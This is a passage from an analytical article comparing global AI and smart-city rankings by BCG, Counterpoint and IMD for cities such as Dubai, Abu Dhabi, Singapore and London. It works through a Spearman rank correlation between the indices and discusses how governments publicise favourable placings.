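| Hong Kong | 10 | 36 | unknown (19 in 2025) | unknown |

The BCG places come from the leaderboard in Awad and colleagues. Most of the IMD places come from The Place Brand Observer's *IMD Smart City Index 2026* (2026), and Singapore's comes from a government page, Smart Nation Singapore's *Our achievements*. Searches found no 2026 IMD place for Hong Kong, so the table uses its place in the previous edition, as listed by Human Resources Online (2025).

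The Observer's entries for Riyadh and London give only the best rank each city could have. Abu Dhabi was first in the Middle East, so Riyadh must be below it. The press release *Paris Outpaces London as Europe's Top AI City* (2026) puts Paris fifth and London somewhere below it. London may not be in the top ten. East Asian cities hold six of those places and San Francisco, New York and Paris hold three, leaving one, which goes to Singapore if The Observer doesn't count it as East Asian.

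The same rank can also mean different things in samples of different sizes. Riyadh's 24th place in IMD's ranking is in the top sixth, while its 33rd place in BCG's is just below the middle. But BCG was selective about its cities, whereas IMD included small places such as the Saudi desert town of AlUla, so the middle of BCG's table is probably a higher standard than the middle of IMD's.

### Abu Dhabi and Singapore

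Abu Dhabi does best in indexes that reward government spending and organisation. In The Observer's index it ranked fifth for its operating environment and sixth for public investment, but 27th for research and 30th for commercial activity. In BCG's index it made the top ten in only one of the five domains, enablers. Dubai made the top ten for outcomes, adoption and ways of working, and finished eight points ahead of Abu Dhabi.

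Akram Awad, the lead author of BCG's report, told Cities Today that cities need governance that gets them past "initial proofs of concept to actual execution and scale". He was speaking about cities in general, but Counterpoint's index can still count projects that haven't reached that stage, which could explain part of the gap between Abu Dhabi's third place and 20th place in the two rankings.

Rankings can differ because they define infrastructure differently. Counterpoint gave Abu Dhabi full marks for mobile broadband, but البيان reports that The Observer ranked the city 33rd of 57 for infrastructure, a category that includes computing capacity. Both results could be right, because most of the city's planned data centre campus hasn't been built yet.

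Abu Dhabi scored 6.8 for research and 4.2 for commercial activity. If the maximum is 100, the 30 cities below it in research all scored between zero and 6.8, so one new laboratory could move a city several places. A few cities must be far ahead of the rest, which favors San Francisco, the city The Observer ranks first.

Singapore ranks first in Counterpoint's index and 11th in BCG's, where it was only one point behind San Francisco in seventh. It scored 76, the same as Beijing and Seoul. BCG placed Singapore in the top ten for ways of working, which includes how the government is organised, but not for outcomes or adoption. Counterpoint probably gives more weight to an active government than BCG does.

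### London, Hong Kong and the European cities

London leads BCG's index by five points and ranks in the top ten in every domain except enablers. Part of its lead comes from outcomes such as quality of life and economic opportunity, and London was rich long before it had AI. BCG's data include a group of "AI-light performers", cities with good outcomes and relatively few uses of AI. Consultancy.uk's *London the world’s ‘most intelligent city’ according to BCG AI benchmark* (2026) also questions how much AI is improving outcomes for Londoners, and mentions opposition to a new data centre on one of the city's best-known streets.

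Paris shows the effect of the opposite emphasis. It is 30 places behind London in BCG's ranking but ahead of London in The Observer's index. Paris is home to Mistral, one of Europe's best-known developers of AI models, which should help the city in a ranking of research and investment but does little for residents using a council website.

Hong Kong has the widest known range in the table, from tenth in Counterpoint's ranking to 36th in BCG's. *Hong Kong Trails Singapore in New Global AI Cities Ranking* (finews.asia, 2026) gives only a general explanation, a lag in "several areas of digital maturity". Hong Kong is outside the top ten in all five of BCG's domains, so it's hard to tell which one lowered its rank most.

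Zurich, Oslo and Geneva took the first three places in IMD's ranking, whereas London was the only European city in Counterpoint's top 15. IMD's *Transparency and public trust are key to urban success* (2026) says the top cities do better on institutions and infrastructure than on technology. Shenzhen, ninth in Counterpoint's index, fell 18 places in IMD's 2026 ranking, from 50th to about 68th. Because IMD takes residents' views into account, a world centre for robotics can rank low if its residents are not especially satisfied with its transport or government.

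Residents also rate Dubai and Abu Dhabi highly. Middle East AI News' *Dubai, Abu Dhabi top Arab cities in IMD Smart City Index* (2026) puts trust in online government services at 95.7 percent in Dubai and 89 percent in Abu Dhabi. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because people in the UAE can face penalties for criticising the authorities, and foreigners who dislike living there can leave. But Dubai also does well in the indices that rely less on opinion.

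### How closely do Counterpoint and BCG agree?

A rank correlation puts a number on how similar two orders are. The usual one is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cities, d is the difference between a city's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling out and makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

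All of Counterpoint's 2026 top ten are in BCG's index, so we can renumber them from 1 to 10 in BCG's order and compare.

| City | Counterpoint rank | BCG rank out of 61 | BCG rank among the ten | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 11 | 7 | −6 | 36 |
| Seoul | 2 | 10 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Abu Dhabi | 3 | 20 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| Dubai | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| San Francisco | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
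| London | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Beijing | 7 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Shanghai | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Shenzhen | 9 | 14 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 10 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 142, so:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 142) / (10 × 99) = 1 − 852/990 ≈ 0.14

That is close to no agreement. If we shuffled ten cities at random, the squared differences would average 165, only slightly more than 142.

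The correlation changes with how ties are handled and which cities are included. BCG publishes its scores as whole numbers, and several of these cities have the same score. Treating them as ties raises the correlation to about 0.20. Singapore and Abu Dhabi account for half of the sum of squared rank differences (142), and without them the correlation is 0.55 across the other eight cities.

Looking only at Counterpoint's top ten also understates how far the indices agree overall, because strong cities are harder to rank against each other than against weak ones. Suppose two indices rank the same 20 cities and agree on which ten belong in the top half, but their orders within each half are unrelated. The correlation between the two rankings would be zero within the top ten and about 0.75 across all 20.

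Something similar seems to be true here. Nine of Counterpoint's top ten are in BCG's top 20, whereas a random ten of BCG's 61 cities would include about three of those 20. The two firms mostly agree that these are strong cities, but not on their order. But New York, Washington and Amsterdam are in BCG's top five and outside Counterpoint's top ten. Counterpoint's full table isn't public, so we can't calculate the correlation across all the cities in both indices.

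BCG and IMD agree more closely on the cities in the first table. Both put London first, followed by Dubai, Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Five cities can be ordered in 120 ways, so this match would be unlikely if the indices had nothing in common. BCG and IMD both survey residents, which is probably part of the reason. But five cities are too few to say much about the other places on either list.

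### Which results survive a change of index?

Of the three cities, Dubai places high most consistently across rankings. It is in the top six of three indices and 14th in The Observer's, which is still in the top quarter. Its weakest result comes from the index that puts the most emphasis on research and investment, so Dubai looks stronger at using technology than at inventing it. البيان draws a similar distinction and attributes Dubai's place to the wide use of AI in business and services.

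Riyadh also ranks behind Dubai wherever both cities' positions are known. The gap is 18 places at IMD, 31 places (13 points) at BCG and a reported 32 places at Counterpoint. Riyadh does best at IMD, where it rose three places in 2026. Its residents seem fairly satisfied with the city, which doesn't fit well with the idea that its expensive infrastructure benefits nobody, although IMD's questions aren't about AI.

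Other results depend on the index:

- Singapore is first only at Counterpoint.
- Abu Dhabi is ahead of Dubai at Counterpoint and The Observer, but behind it at BCG and IMD.
- Dubai is ahead of San Francisco at Counterpoint and BCG, but well behind it in The Observer's index.
- Hong Kong is ahead of Riyadh in IMD's 2025 edition and behind it at BCG, where only four points separate them.

A claim that Abu Dhabi has overtaken Dubai in AI is therefore much weaker than a claim that both are ahead of Riyadh.

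### How governments use the rankings

With several indices to choose from, a government can usually find one that ranks it highly. Dubai's government publicised its second place in BCG's ranking in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai ranks second globally in the adoption of AI and intelligent technology*. The headline is slightly wrong, because Dubai ranked second overall and, according to the announcement, first in the adoption domain.

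Hamad Al Mansoori, head of the government agency Digital Dubai, credited the result to the vision of the city's leaders. Khalfan Belhoul, chief executive of the Dubai Future Foundation, said that leadership in AI "is not measured by the number of technologies adopted" but by its effects. Belhoul's point would be a reasonable objection to any index that counts initiatives, including Counterpoint's, in which Dubai also does well. The announcement doesn't mention that New York, Washington and Amsterdam also scored 80.

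A less favourable result can still make a good headline. البيان, which belongs to a Dubai state media company, placed Dubai in the "top 15" when The Observer's index ranked it 14th.

Governments can also pick out single indicators. In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia achieves leading positions in AI indicators in IMD’s 2026 ranking* (2026), the Saudi state news agency highlights the country's second place for awareness of AI-related cybersecurity risks. Any index with many indicators allows this. Even if a country's ranks on 50 indicators were random, it would, on average, finish in the top four of 70 countries on about three of them.

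Singapore's government is more open about its results. Smart Nation Singapore lists the city's IMD smart city ranks year by year under "Our achievements", including the drop from fifth in 2024 to ninth in 2025 and 2026.
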